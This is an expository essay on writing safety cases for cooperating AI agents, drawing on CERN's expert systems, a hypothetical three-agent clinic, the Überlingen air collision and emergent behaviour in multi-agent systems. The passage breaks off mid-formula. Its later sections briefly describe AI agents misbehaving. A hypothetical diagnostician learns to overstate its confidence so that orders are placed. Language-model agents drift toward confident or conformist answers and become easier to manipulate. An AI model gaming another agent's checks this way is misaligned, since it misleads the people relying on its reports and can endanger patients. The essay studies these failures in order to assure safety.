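# Predicting and certifying the behaviour of cooperating AI agents in safety cases

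## From single expert systems to cooperating agents, and what a safety case is

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions from encoded expert knowledge, usually in the form of rules, and advises a person. An agent is a program that pursues its own tasks, decides what to do next and exchanges messages with others. In a multi-agent system, the combined actions of several agents produce the result. Developers have used expert systems and agents in medicine, industry and other fields where a wrong answer can injure someone. In such fields, a developer often has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers know fairly well how to write one for a single expert system but much less about how to write one for a group of agents, because the group's behaviour also depends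 on the messages its members exchange, when those messages arrive and what faults the members share.

### The stand-alone expert system

Expert systems were tested early in medicine. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, date the first programs that matched human experts on bounded but difficult tasks to the early 1970s. Expert systems usually have two parts, which Winn (2002) describes as a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base holds facts and rules, such as "if the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy and the proposed drug is a penicillin, reject the drug". The inference engine compares the rules' conditions with the facts. When a rule's conditions hold, the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule, and it continues until nothing new follows. This is called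 forward chaining. An engine can also work backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. A doctor reads the output and decides what to do.

Such a program is easier to examine than most sources of medical advice because its rules are text that people can read. *Logic engineering in medicine* (Lucas, 1995) recommends writing the rules in a logical language, because logic has exact notions of consistency (no contradictions), soundness (whatever the program derives follows from the rules) and completeness (the program can derive whatever follows from the rules). *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) treats both verification (checking the program against its specification) and validation (checking it against the job that people need done) as fundamental to quality. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Fox and Thomson, 2003) proposes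 searching the knowledge base automatically for inconsistencies and gaps, then having competent people read the rules and run the program on standard cases.

The rest of the safety argument depended on the setting, and above all on the person using the system. John Fox, a cognitive scientist who worked on medical AI at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, reported in his editorial *Safe expert systems* (1990) that people feared catastrophic errors, including errors whose causes nobody could establish. Some had called for restrictions on unsupervised systems in safety-critical work. In response, Fox asked for a way to trace the reasons for an error and, where practical, a skilled supervisor with the power to override the system. Robertson (1997), in *Guest Editorial*, argued that whether an expert system creates a safety problem depends on the context of its use. An occasional mistake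 may be tolerable in a program that supports an operator but not in one that replaces the operator.

A human supervisor is a safeguard, but a weaker one than it seems. Fox later told Muehlhauser (2014), in *John Fox on AI safety*, that AI systems might deskill the professionals who carry final responsibility for their patients.

### Soundness and safety

Fox also insisted that a sound system need not be safe, and titled a 1993 article *On the soundness and safety of expert systems*. A sound system reasons correctly from its knowledge and data, while a safe one does not expose people to unacceptable risk when someone acts on its advice. One can check soundness inside the computer because it is a relation between rules and conclusions, but safety also depends on the patient, the ward and the pharmacy.

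Fox and Thomson observe that a high-quality clinical system that works exactly as its designers intended can still give bad advice if a patient has an unusual combination of conditions or a hospital lacks some resource that the rules assume is available. More proof would not rule this out, since nobody can prove that a knowledge base is clinically complete or objectively correct. It can only record current professional and scientific opinion, which changes. Conversely, a program full of errors does little damage if every error leads to a referral to a doctor. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes a similar lesson from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers high reliability "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

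If soundness is not enough, developers also have to look for hazards directly. Fox and Thomson proposed that they begin work on every clinical system with a short hazard study and assign the system to one of four risk levels. The levels range from systems whose use or misuse has no identifiable effect on the patient's health to systems whose advice can itself cause harm, for example by recommending the wrong drug for a patient. The developer must address each hazard above the lowest level in the design, and then demonstrate by testing that this has been done. One of their examples, that a system might fail "to inform other caregivers about actions taken", is a communication fault, although the scheme was meant for single systems.

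Few suppliers took this up. *Designing Safety into Medical Decisions and Clinical Processes* (Fox, 2001) reported that research interest was beginning to turn from whether clinical systems work to how to make them safe. But in the 2014 interview Fox looked back on Rigorously Engineered Decisions, an early 1990s project to design agents that people could trust with safety-critical decisions. Fox had assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care, as makers of drugs and medical equipment do, but called that assumption naïve and said that safety had taken "a back seat" in commercial tools.

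### Two expert systems at CERN

Engineers had meanwhile begun to join expert systems together, partly to cope with the size of the software. Jennings's *Using GRATE to Build Cooperating Agents for Industrial Control* presents communities of problem solvers as a way to manage the complexity of large process-control software. In such a community, each agent can solve some problems alone and more by sharing tasks and information, and the community should degrade gracefully when something breaks.

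In *Transforming Standalone Expert Systems into a Community of Cooperating Agents*, Jennings, Varga and colleagues (1993) reported an experiment that applied the idea to real equipment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They started from two programs that already helped the operators of CERN's Proton Synchrotron, a complex of accelerators that fed beams into larger machines. BEDES (Beam Diagnostic Expert System) traced a weak or stray beam to a wrong setting or a broken controller, such as a switching magnet with the wrong timing. CODES (Control Diagnostic Expert System) looked for faults in the control system, a network of thousands of hardware and software modules. A control-system fault usually disturbed the beam, so BEDES would detect the symptom when only CODES could find the cause. Each program reported separately to the operator, who had to translate between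 the reports and judge whether they agreed.

Both programs kept an agenda of hypotheses about what might be at fault. They took the highest-rated hypothesis, tested it against readings from the accelerator, and if necessary generated more detailed hypotheses to test next. The researchers left this reasoning largely unchanged. They split the control loop into steps that an outside program could start and stop, and used a general framework called GRATE to build a cooperation layer above each expert system. One module of the layer issued commands to the expert system below. Another chose which tasks to do locally, which to delegate and which requests to accept. A third found agents that could supply a piece of information, sent results to other agents and answered their requests.

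Both agents had the same rules in this layer but differed in two sets of records. An agent's self model listed the tasks its expert system could perform, with the inputs each task required and the results it produced. Its acquaintance model described the other agent, in particular the information that agent could use. For instance, BEDES's model of CODES specified that CODES could use hypotheses about individual elements of the accelerator, whether untested, confirmed or unconfirmed. CODES could not use hypotheses about whole subsystems, so BEDES did not send them.

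When the beam weakens, BEDES compares the readings with archived ideal values, lists the elements that might be responsible and sends the list to CODES, which translates each element into the chain of control modules that operates it. Both agents then search for the fault. If BEDES confirms a hypothesis, CODES raises the rating of its own related hypotheses by 30 and turns to them sooner; if BEDES fails to confirm it, CODES lowers them by 20. The new ratings take effect only when CODES next reorders its agenda, because it may be in the middle of a test. CODES's behaviour at a given moment therefore depends on its rules, its data, and the content and timing of the messages from BEDES.

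The two agents had no global controller, though Jennings and colleagues grant that one would have been the easiest way to keep the community coherent. It could have stopped misleading information from spreading, kept agents from competing for a resource that only one of them could use, and prevented them from undoing or repeating one another's work. They decided against it because the network could not carry enough data to keep everyone informed of everything, a program with a local view is simpler to design, and a controller would have been a bottleneck whose failure brought down the whole system. These are good reasons, and the last concerns safety. But without a controller, the cooperation layers had to deal with every problem it would have prevented.

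If CODES found a fault where BEDES had found none, the combined system was designed to show the operator CODES's answer, with a short note about the conflict. This assumed that a program working at a lower level was more reliable. Jennings and colleagues thought this rule too simple and wanted a mechanism that would look for the source of the disagreement. The rule was part of neither expert system, so an assessor could have reviewed every line of both without finding it.

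The team tested the community in real time, using a development mode of the accelerator that let them introduce faults deliberately without disturbing the physicists' beams. The conversion worked, with small changes to the old programs. The reported results cover design and effort, not how often the two agents reached the right diagnosis, so the experiment shows that such systems can cooperate but not whether cooperation makes them more dependable. Although neither program had a bug, both agents began at the same end of the list of suspects, so they searched the same small part of the machine when they had the least information. The researchers then proposed dividing the system into seven agents, in keeping with the common hope that smaller parts are simpler and more reliable.

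### Agents in medical care

Medical care is more dispersed than an accelerator control room. For example, a general practitioner suspects breast cancer, a hospital specialist confirms it, and then nurses, a home care organisation and the general practitioner share the treatment. Huang, Jennings and Fox presented a design for this situation in *An Agent Architecture for Distributed Medical Care* (1995). They gave each participant an agent, meaning a computer system together with its user. They kept medical facts, general rules of inference and the control of those rules in three separate layers, so that a change in medical knowledge would not affect the other two layers.

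Their agents coordinated through explicit records. An accountability relation specified which agent answered to which other agent for a given type of task. Before accepting a task, an agent checked that it had the time and equipment, and it then recorded a commitment to the task. A convention specified the grounds on which an agent could drop a commitment and which messages had to follow. For example, if the equipment for an operation became unavailable, the responsible agent would drop the task and notify the agent that had requested it, which could then ask someone else. The design also distinguished tasks cancelled before they began from tasks abandoned partway through. Cancelling a treatment that nobody has begun rarely creates problems that need repair, but a patient who has taken a drug for some time may need help coming off it.

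The most important safety feature was user approval, which was not a new idea. In general the computer could not act on its own inferences, and the user had to endorse a result before the agent sent it to anyone outside. A doctor who preferred a different consultant could block the referral. Huang and colleagues built a prototype for cancer care, and two senior clinical managers judged that the cooperation strategy would give useful guidance, but their opinion is little evidence of safety.

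The arrangement is rather different when no person endorses each message. In a hypothetical clinic, an interviewer agent questions the patient and writes up the history, a diagnostician agent uses the history to propose a diagnosis, and a prescriber agent uses both to order a drug. The first half of this chain comes from *Reliable Agent Systems*, a 2003–04 University of Edinburgh lecture in which a patient asks a diagnostician for a diagnosis and the diagnostician requests an interview before it answers. Adding a prescriber means that an error can lead to a wrong drug order as well as wrong advice. If the patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the interviewer must pick it up and record it, and the record must reach the prescriber, before the prescriber can apply the rule that would block an unsafe order.

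Most agents today use a language model where BEDES and CODES used hand-written rules. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes such an agent as taking instructions from people, reasoning and planning in several steps, and acting through software tools or physical equipment.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and certificates

A safety case for the clinic would begin with hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. For example, a penicillin order for an allergic patient is a hazard. The harm is an allergic reaction, which happens only if a pharmacist dispenses the drug and the patient takes it. The case would also state the operating conditions, which are the situations in which the developer claims the system is safe (some standards call this the operational design domain). For the clinic, the conditions might be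 that the patients are adult outpatients with retrievable medical records and that a pharmacist is on duty.

Different industries define a safety case in much the same way. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, defines it as a set of documents whose evidence supports a sound and persuasive argument for a system's safety in a specified use and environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives a similar definition. Both definitions limit the claim to a particular setting, so a case written for adult outpatients does little to show that the same system is safe on a children's ward.

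Bishop and colleagues divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence, a scheme that they derive from the work of Stephen Toulmin on how people reason in practice. For the prescriber alone, a small tree might run like this:

- Claim: within the operating conditions, the prescriber never orders a drug to which the patient has a known allergy.
  - Argument: a wrong order requires a missing rule, a rule that the program fails to apply, or a history without the allergy in it. The sub-claims below exclude each of these.
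    - Sub-claim: the knowledge base has a rule for every known allergy to a drug on the clinic's list. Evidence: a signed review by two pharmacists.
    - Sub-claim: the program applies every rule whose conditions hold. Evidence: a formal proof about the inference engine, and a log of test cases.
    - Sub-claim: the history that reaches the prescriber lists all the patient's known allergies. Evidence: an audit of the clinic's records.

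Without the line marked "argument", the reader has no reason to think that the documents together exclude the hazard. Bishop and colleagues often found this link between evidence and claim tenuous in software safety cases. Real trees are also far larger. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

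The sub-claim about the history needs the most attention. An audit of the records could support it while nurses entered allergies by hand. Once the interviewer agent writes the history, evidence about the prescriber cannot support it, however good the prescriber is. Bishop and colleagues accept the general consequence that nobody can call a component safe in isolation. A supplier can show that a component meets its specification, and the builder of the whole system must then show that it suits the application and does not interfere with neighbouring components. The Ministry of Defence accordingly tells its projects to integrate or reconcile the safety cases of sub-systems with the case for the whole. When a system goes into use with several restrictions, the Ministry also tells them to consider whether those restrictions might interact and reduce safety.

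Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. To make this decision, the body commonly reads a safety case. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the documents that a supplier must submit: a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log (a running record of the hazards and how they are handled). NHS England issues a Clinical Authority to Release once its Clinical Safety Group has signed these off and the other checks are complete. The current versions of the underlying standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all the focus groups, which met in 2025, found important matters missing from the standards, including the governance of AI and "complex system interactions". Both omissions would affect the clinic with three agents.

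### Reliability without a boundary

Much of the evidence in a traditional safety case consists of reliability figures. The Edinburgh lecture sets out the usual way to obtain them in five steps:

1. Define the boundaries of the system.
2. Identify the components inside those boundaries.
3. Assess the reliability of each component under the operating conditions that the engineers expect.
4. Estimate the reliability of the whole from the reliabilities of the components and their interactions.
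5. Rely on that estimate whenever the system runs.

Whether an engineer can follow this recipe depends on who controls the group's membership. In a closed team, one owner decides which agents belong, can inspect each of them, and can forbid changes. The CERN pair was a closed team, although Jennings and colleagues called their system "open", meaning that new agents could be added as the laboratory developed them, not that outsiders could add their own. If one hospital owns the interviewer, the diagnostician and the prescriber, it can draw the boundary, list the components, test each of them and keep the versions fixed. The estimate for the whole system is still hard, because it must account for how the agents interact.

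An open group is one that other parties may join, leave or alter without the consent of whoever wrote the safety case. The Edinburgh lecture discussed such groups at a time when decision support systems for cancer care were starting to appear as open-source components on web portals. It concluded that they have "No boundary. No definitive measure of dependability. No stability over time." Without a boundary there is no complete list of components from which to calculate the dependability of the whole group. Any such figure would become invalid as soon as an agent joined or changed. An engineer can still test a single agent, but must guess the test conditions because they include interactions with unknown agents.

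Those partners can cause trouble even when they are not faulty. In the lecture's example, a program written for Dutch auctions, where the price falls until someone accepts it, enters an English auction, where the price rises. It waits forever for the price to fall to 8 while the bidding climbs past 10, even though each program follows its own rules correctly.

The standards of the time offered little help. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related software, marked artificial intelligence "Not Recommended" for software architecture design. The lecturer presented that entry alongside a 2002 speech in which Tony Blair, then British prime minister, looked forward to an intelligent decision support system for breast cancer. A guidance document on functional safety and AI has since appeared, but Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still considered it an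 open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

As a partial remedy, the lecture suggests that the vendor supply a function instead of a fixed reliability figure, because the reliability of a component in an open group becomes known only at deployment. The buyer enters the conditions of use and obtains a reliability for those conditions. For a hospital buying a prescriber, the conditions include the behaviour of the interviewer and the diagnostician, which the hospital would have to describe before it could use the function.

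## How interaction makes behaviour hard to predict

To state the conditions of use for its prescriber, the hospital would have to describe what the interviewer and the diagnostician do. But the behaviour of each depends partly on the other and on the prescriber. This makes prediction hard because a group can get into far more situations than its members can separately, and the members may hold conflicting beliefs or change in response to one another. Goals that suit each member may also fail to achieve the group's goal when combined.

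### Combinations and orders

Suppose an agent can be in any of m states, such as "waiting for a history" or "checking for allergies". A group of k such agents has up to m^k joint states, each specifying what every agent is doing at one moment. Five agents with ten states each have up to 100,000 joint states, but a tester who examined each agent alone would see only 50 individual states. Adding a sixth agent with ten states would raise the maximum to 1,000,000 joint states. The agents' rules usually exclude many of these combinations, but someone has to work out which ones they exclude.

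The order of events also matters. Even if every agent always takes the same steps in the same order, the steps of different agents can interleave in many ways. Three agents that take five steps each can interleave in 15!/(5! × 5! × 5!) = 756,756 orders. 15! is the number of ways to order fifteen steps, and dividing by 5! for each agent excludes the orders that would shuffle that agent's own steps. Two agents can interleave in 252 orders, and four can interleave in more than 11 billion.

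The clinic shows how one of these orders can do harm. Suppose the patient describes the symptoms at once but has to look for an old letter to find out which drug caused an allergic reaction. The following can then happen:

1. The interviewer records the symptoms.
2. The diagnostician reads the history.
3. The diagnostician sends a diagnosis of a bacterial infection to the prescriber.
4. The prescriber reads the history, which lists no allergy.
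5. The interviewer adds the penicillin allergy.
6. The prescriber orders penicillin.

No agent has broken a rule. With two steps each, the three agents could interleave in 90 orders, but most of these are impossible because the diagnostician waits for the symptoms and the prescriber waits for the diagnosis. That leaves five, which differ in when the interviewer adds the allergy. Three are safe. In the other two, the interviewer adds it after the prescriber has read the history, so the patient gets the wrong drug. Engineers call a fault that depends on the order of events a race condition. Testing can easily miss it. For example, if every test patient names the allergy straight away, a thousand successful tests will cover only one order.

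### Conflicting beliefs

At step 4 the agents also disagree about what the blank allergy field means. The interviewer left it blank because the patient had not yet answered, while the prescriber treats the blank as "no allergies". Ladkin (2009), in *Securing the Interface*, proposed four criteria that would exclude this and related problems when people and machines work together on a task:

- Coherent views: the participants' views of the state of the world never contradict one another.
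- Shared knowledge: if several agents need to know certain parameters to reach a common goal, all of them know the true values.
- Bounded rationality: no situation arises in which a safety-related decision demands more reasoning or action than the agent can manage.
- Procedural completeness: for every reachable combination of the relevant parameters, each agent has an explicit procedure.

Coherence is weaker than shared knowledge. In Ladkin's example, a pilot wonders what the autopilot is doing. A pilot who is wrong about the autopilot's mode has an incoherent view. One who admits to not knowing the mode has a coherent view but still lacks a fact that matters. Similarly, a prescriber that treated the blank field as "unknown" would agree with the interviewer but could not yet order a drug safely.

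Ladkin knew of real violations of procedural completeness, even though the requirement seems too obvious to need stating. His colleague Bernd Sieker modelled the rules that staff on lightly used German railway lines follow to dispatch trains by spoken messages alone. At several points, the rules did not explicitly require anyone to take the next step.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo aircraft near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation reconstructed the last minutes from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings, and found no technical defect in either aircraft (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

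Both aircraft carried TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), a device that detects nearby aircraft by radio. As Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, explains, TCAS estimates the time to a possible collision by dividing the distance R between the aircraft by the speed at which that distance is shrinking:

τ = R / (−dR/dt)

At cruising altitude it typically alerts the crew to traffic when τ falls to 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The devices in the two aircraft coordinate their first advisories, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

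Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. The one controller in Zurich responsible for them was working at two screens on two radio frequencies while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his screens and disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. He was occupied with a delayed Airbus and did not notice the conflict. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed it about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by telephone.

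The table gives the main events of the last 50 seconds, in Universal Time.

| Time | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | Commander tells the pilot flying to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the instruction | Descent begins; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, which the pilot begins about two seconds later |
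| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction, then gives the wrong position for the Boeing | Crew acknowledges and continues down | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS advises a faster descent, and the pilot complies |
| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's report while dealing with the Airbus | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS advises a faster climb; the descent continues | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

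Either set of instructions alone would have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have worked if TCAS had not reacted. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS advisories would also have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. But the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so the two safeguards together brought the aircraft to the same height.

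Ladkin argues that the use of the collision avoidance system, TCAS, was a necessary cause of the accident. The Boeing left its altitude only because of the TCAS advisory. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Many people said after the accident that TCAS had worked perfectly. Ladkin replies that the electronics did, but that the avoidance system also includes the crews, because no aircraft moves out of the way without them.

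The participants did not have a consistent view of the situation. The controller believed that the Boeing was level at 36,000 feet when it was already descending. His radar picture refreshed only every twelve seconds and did not clearly show the descent until 21:35:24. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when the Boeing was to their left. Ladkin infers that the Tupolev's commander then believed there was a third aircraft that nobody could see, and shows that a rational pilot with that belief could have decided to descend. The investigators wrote only that the controller's mistake about the Boeing's position temporarily unsettled the crew. The Tupolev began to descend several seconds before he made that mistake, so belief in a third aircraft could help explain why the crew continued to descend, but not why they started.

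Not everyone knew the relevant facts, either. TCAS did not report its advisories to the ground, so the controller depended on the pilots to tell him by radio. The Boeing's copilot was away from his seat when the advisory came, and the frequency was then busy, so 23 seconds passed before the crew reported the descent. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. In Ladkin's view, every TCAS encounter in controlled airspace violates the shared-knowledge criterion, because the controller always learns of the manoeuvre after it has begun.

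The controller's workload violated the bounded-rationality criterion because he was doing three jobs at once, which the BFU judged he could not do safely.

Procedural completeness is harder to assess, because the Tupolev's crew had conflicting procedures. Their manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. International rules left the choice to the pilot's judgement and did not cover conflicts between an advisory and a controller's instruction. Ladkin's wording requires an explicit procedure for every situation, but it should also require that the procedures agree.

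The four criteria describe the accident well, but the fit is weak evidence for them because Ladkin derived the coherence criterion from this collision. Ladkin also calls the list far from complete and recommends it mainly for analysing hazards that designers can anticipate.

### Collision avoidance after Überlingen

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller told them otherwise, unless it was too dangerous to comply. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, now gives the advisory priority, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website.

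Engineers also changed the logic of TCAS. The version aboard both aircraft could reverse an advisory, for instance from "descend" to "climb", but only under strict conditions meant to prevent frequent reversals. One condition was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. At Überlingen they were descending at almost the same altitude, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories. Before the accident, engineers had developed a modification that, according to Eurocontrol's analysis, would have produced a reversal and enough separation if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) describes reversal logic of this kind in TCAS version 7.1. The BFU also wanted TCAS to send its advisories to controllers automatically, but Clancey and colleagues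 still listed this as a proposal nine years later.

Ladkin objected to requiring pilots to obey TCAS. Researchers had proved its algorithms correct for encounters between two aircraft, but the algorithms resolve conflicts one pair at a time, and other researchers had shown that such methods fail for some larger groups. For example, suppose aircraft A and B fly towards each other while C descends towards both. If TCAS resolves the conflict between A and B first, it might tell B to climb and A to descend. It must then separate B from C, so it tells B to climb faster and C to descend. A and C are now both descending and might collide. In 2004 nobody knew whether the algorithms could always resolve this case.

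Ladkin wanted researchers to establish exactly when the algorithms work before anyone made obedience compulsory. Ladkin (2012), in *Aerial Collision Avoidance*, reports that Peter Brooker, a former chief scientist at the air traffic company NATS, thought the call for this verification unwise. For two aircraft, the BFU has the better argument, because the advisories are complementary and protect people reliably only if each crew can count on the other to obey. But the rule also applies to groups of three aircraft, and a proof about pairs does not carry over to them.

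### Local goals and the goal of the group

Agents can also fail together when none of them is mistaken about the facts. Suppose the interviewer must record every allergy the patient mentions, and the prescriber must never order a drug that conflicts with the record. If nobody asks about allergies and the patient does not mention one, both agents can do their tasks correctly and still give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

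The usual name for behaviour that arises from interaction, and is not a property of any single agent, is emergent behaviour. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the idea a precise form. Let F* be the global specification, meaning what the designer really wants from the whole group, and let F₁ to Fₙ be the specifications of the n individual agents. Harmful emergence occurs when

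F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ Fₙ is true but F* is false,

so that every agent meets its own specification and the group does not do what the designer wanted. The designer approximates twice on the way from F* to a working system. The first approximation divides the global goal into local ones, and the second produces agents that meet the local goals, usually imperfectly. Software projects of every kind involve the second. Altmann and colleagues trace emergence mainly to the first, because a local goal often leaves out what the other agents will do.

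They showed this in two gridworlds, boards where agents move one square at a time. Two agents had to reach a set of targets in as few steps as possible. An agent lost 1 point for each step and gained 50 for each target. Some agents planned a short route through the targets. Others learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and could observe only their own position and the nearest target's. The researchers prepared each agent alone, then put two on the board together, as might happen in a factory that buys robots from different suppliers.

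In the first gridworld, five coins lay along a quarter circle, and one agent started equally far from the coins at the two ends. If it chose the end nearer to its partner, the partner reached every coin first and collected all five in 20 steps, while the first agent followed behind and collected nothing. In the second gridworld, each agent had to reach a target in the other's room through a doorway one square wide. They started equally far from the doorway, arrived together and blocked each other until the experiment ended after 30 steps. Each agent was taking the shortest route, which was the right decision for an agent alone.

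To prevent this, the researchers changed the local goals and observations without giving the agents a full view of the group. For the planning agents, they weighted each step by its position on the board, which removed the ties between routes. When choosing a coin, the learning agents now treated it as farther away if the other agent stood on the path to it. At the doorway, one learning agent first made a short detour to an extra target.

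The researchers generated 20 random arrangements of between 2 and 12 coins, and chasing occurred in 15 of them. These changes saved both kinds of agent at least four steps on average. At the doorway, the learning agents now finished in 13 steps on average and the planning agents in 16.8. Learning was less dependable, since only six of ten training runs on the doorway task produced a usable agent.

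For a safety case, the definition is more useful than the remedies. An assessor can use it to check, for each hazard, whether the local specifications together exclude that hazard. The remedies were designed by people who had already watched the agents fail and knew where the ties were. They tested the doorway remedy only on the layout that had caused the failure, and a different layout might create a new tie. Altmann and colleagues also assume that the designer can state F* correctly, which is easy for the coin example but much harder for a clinic.

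### Agents that adapt to one another

So far we have assumed that the agents' rules stay the same. If agents learn, a change in one alters the environment of the others and can make another perform worse even though nobody has modified it. In *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, Faulkner and Nicholson (2023) include adaptation and feedback loops among the properties that make such systems hard to model. They also expect software agents to take over roles that human users used to fill.

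Testing the agents separately is not enough, because each agent adjusts to the other. Suppose the prescriber orders a drug without consulting a doctor only when the diagnostician's stated confidence exceeds a threshold. The prescriber learns from its mistakes and raises the threshold by b points for every point by which the diagnostician overstates its confidence. The diagnostician learns which diagnoses lead to an order and overstates its confidence by a points for every point the threshold has risen. An initial overstatement of one point becomes ab points after one round of adjustment and (ab)ⁿ points after n rounds.

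If a is 1.2 and b is 0.5, the overstatement shrinks by 40 per cent a round and soon disappears. If b is 1.2 instead, it grows by 44 per cent a round and exceeds six points after five rounds. The diagnostician is the same in both cases, but the clinic's stability depends on the product ab, which is a property of the pair. A supplier who tested the diagnostician with a slow-learning prescriber would therefore have good evidence about that pair, but not about a clinic where the prescriber learns faster.

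The hospital could stop this loop by forbidding both agents to learn after testing. But an agent built on a language model could still change its behaviour without retraining, because the model's output depends on the earlier messages in its conversation.

Feedback can arise between systems that do not learn. Fourteen seconds after the first advisory at Überlingen, the Boeing's TCAS calculated that the conflict persisted and advised a faster descent. This would have widened the gap if the Tupolev had been climbing, but the BFU found that the gap shrank when the Boeing's pilot complied, because the Tupolev was also descending. The Tupolev's TCAS took 28 seconds to strengthen its own advisory, because the two devices do not coordinate when they strengthen advisories.

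### Unpredictable, or only expensive to compute

Anyone who knew the layout and both planned routes could have predicted that the agents would meet at the blocked doorway. It would surprise only someone who had examined the agents one at a time. Yet Altmann and colleagues' gridworld experiments are meant to illustrate emergence that involves many kinds of feedback, which they describe as unpredictable.

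Much of the difficulty in this section is computational. If a group is closed, its rules are known and it has finitely many states, a computer can in principle examine every joint state and every order of events. A laptop can check 756,756 orders in moments. But twenty agents with ten states each have up to 10²⁰ joint states, and a machine checking a billion of them a second would need more than 3,000 years. Proof tools can often avoid visiting every state, but the computation they need in the worst case also rises steeply with the number of agents. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) warn in *Safer Complex Systems* that complexity is outstripping engineering methods. Better methods and faster computers could narrow that gap.

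Other obstacles would remain however fast computers became. If an agent chooses truly at random between two equally distant coins, a calculation can give the probability of each choice but not the choice itself. In an open group, nobody can compute the behaviour of an agent that has not yet joined. The timing of events may also be impossible to know in advance, and small differences in timing can have large effects. When Clancey and colleagues simulated the Überlingen scenario repeatedly, the aircraft passed less than 50 feet apart in one run and more than 600 feet apart in another.

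Prediction also has a logical limit. Two very simple agents that exchange messages through queues of unlimited length can imitate any computer program, and no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do. Real queues have a maximum length, so prediction is possible in principle, but it often requires a very large amount of computation.

A safety case only has to show that the hazards are excluded, or are rare enough to accept, and this is sometimes possible even when the exact course of events cannot be predicted. In the clinic, nobody can predict when the patient will find the old letter. But if the prescriber has to wait until the interviewer has recorded an answer about allergies before reading the history, only the three safe orders remain, and how long the patient takes no longer affects this hazard. The hospital would then have to deal with a new hazard, because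 a patient who never finds the letter may wait indefinitely for treatment.

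## How errors and bad habits spread in teams of language-model agents

Making the prescriber wait for an answer about allergies does not help if the answer is wrong. Suppose the patient mentions a childhood rash after taking amoxicillin, a penicillin, and the language-model interviewer shortens this to "no serious drug reactions". The diagnostician reads the summary and writes "no known allergies" at the top of its diagnosis. The prescriber now has two documents that agree, and it orders penicillin.

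The prescriber could not check the history because it never saw the conversation, and it had no obvious reason to try because both documents looked normal. The documents' agreement did not confirm the history, since the diagnostician had only repeated the interviewer's mistake. BEDES and CODES exchanged hypotheses in a fixed format, but language-model agents mostly send each other prose, and each has to decide what to leave out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that a single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory, while a team has to compress what it has learned into messages and loses some of it.

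### How an error grows

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two real examples from teams of agents that forecast the probabilities of events. In one team, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, the agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the resulting pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

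Groups of agents also have trouble when each member holds a different piece of the evidence. Anthropic tested this in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). A Chinese account of the experiments, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), reports that even the best groups chose the right option only about 85 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the evidence. Making the agents more sceptical led them to dismiss correct objections, while keeping them open-minded made them easier to manipulate.

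*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection. Let s(t) be a list of the probabilities that each agent holds the error after t rounds of messages. While few agents hold it,

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

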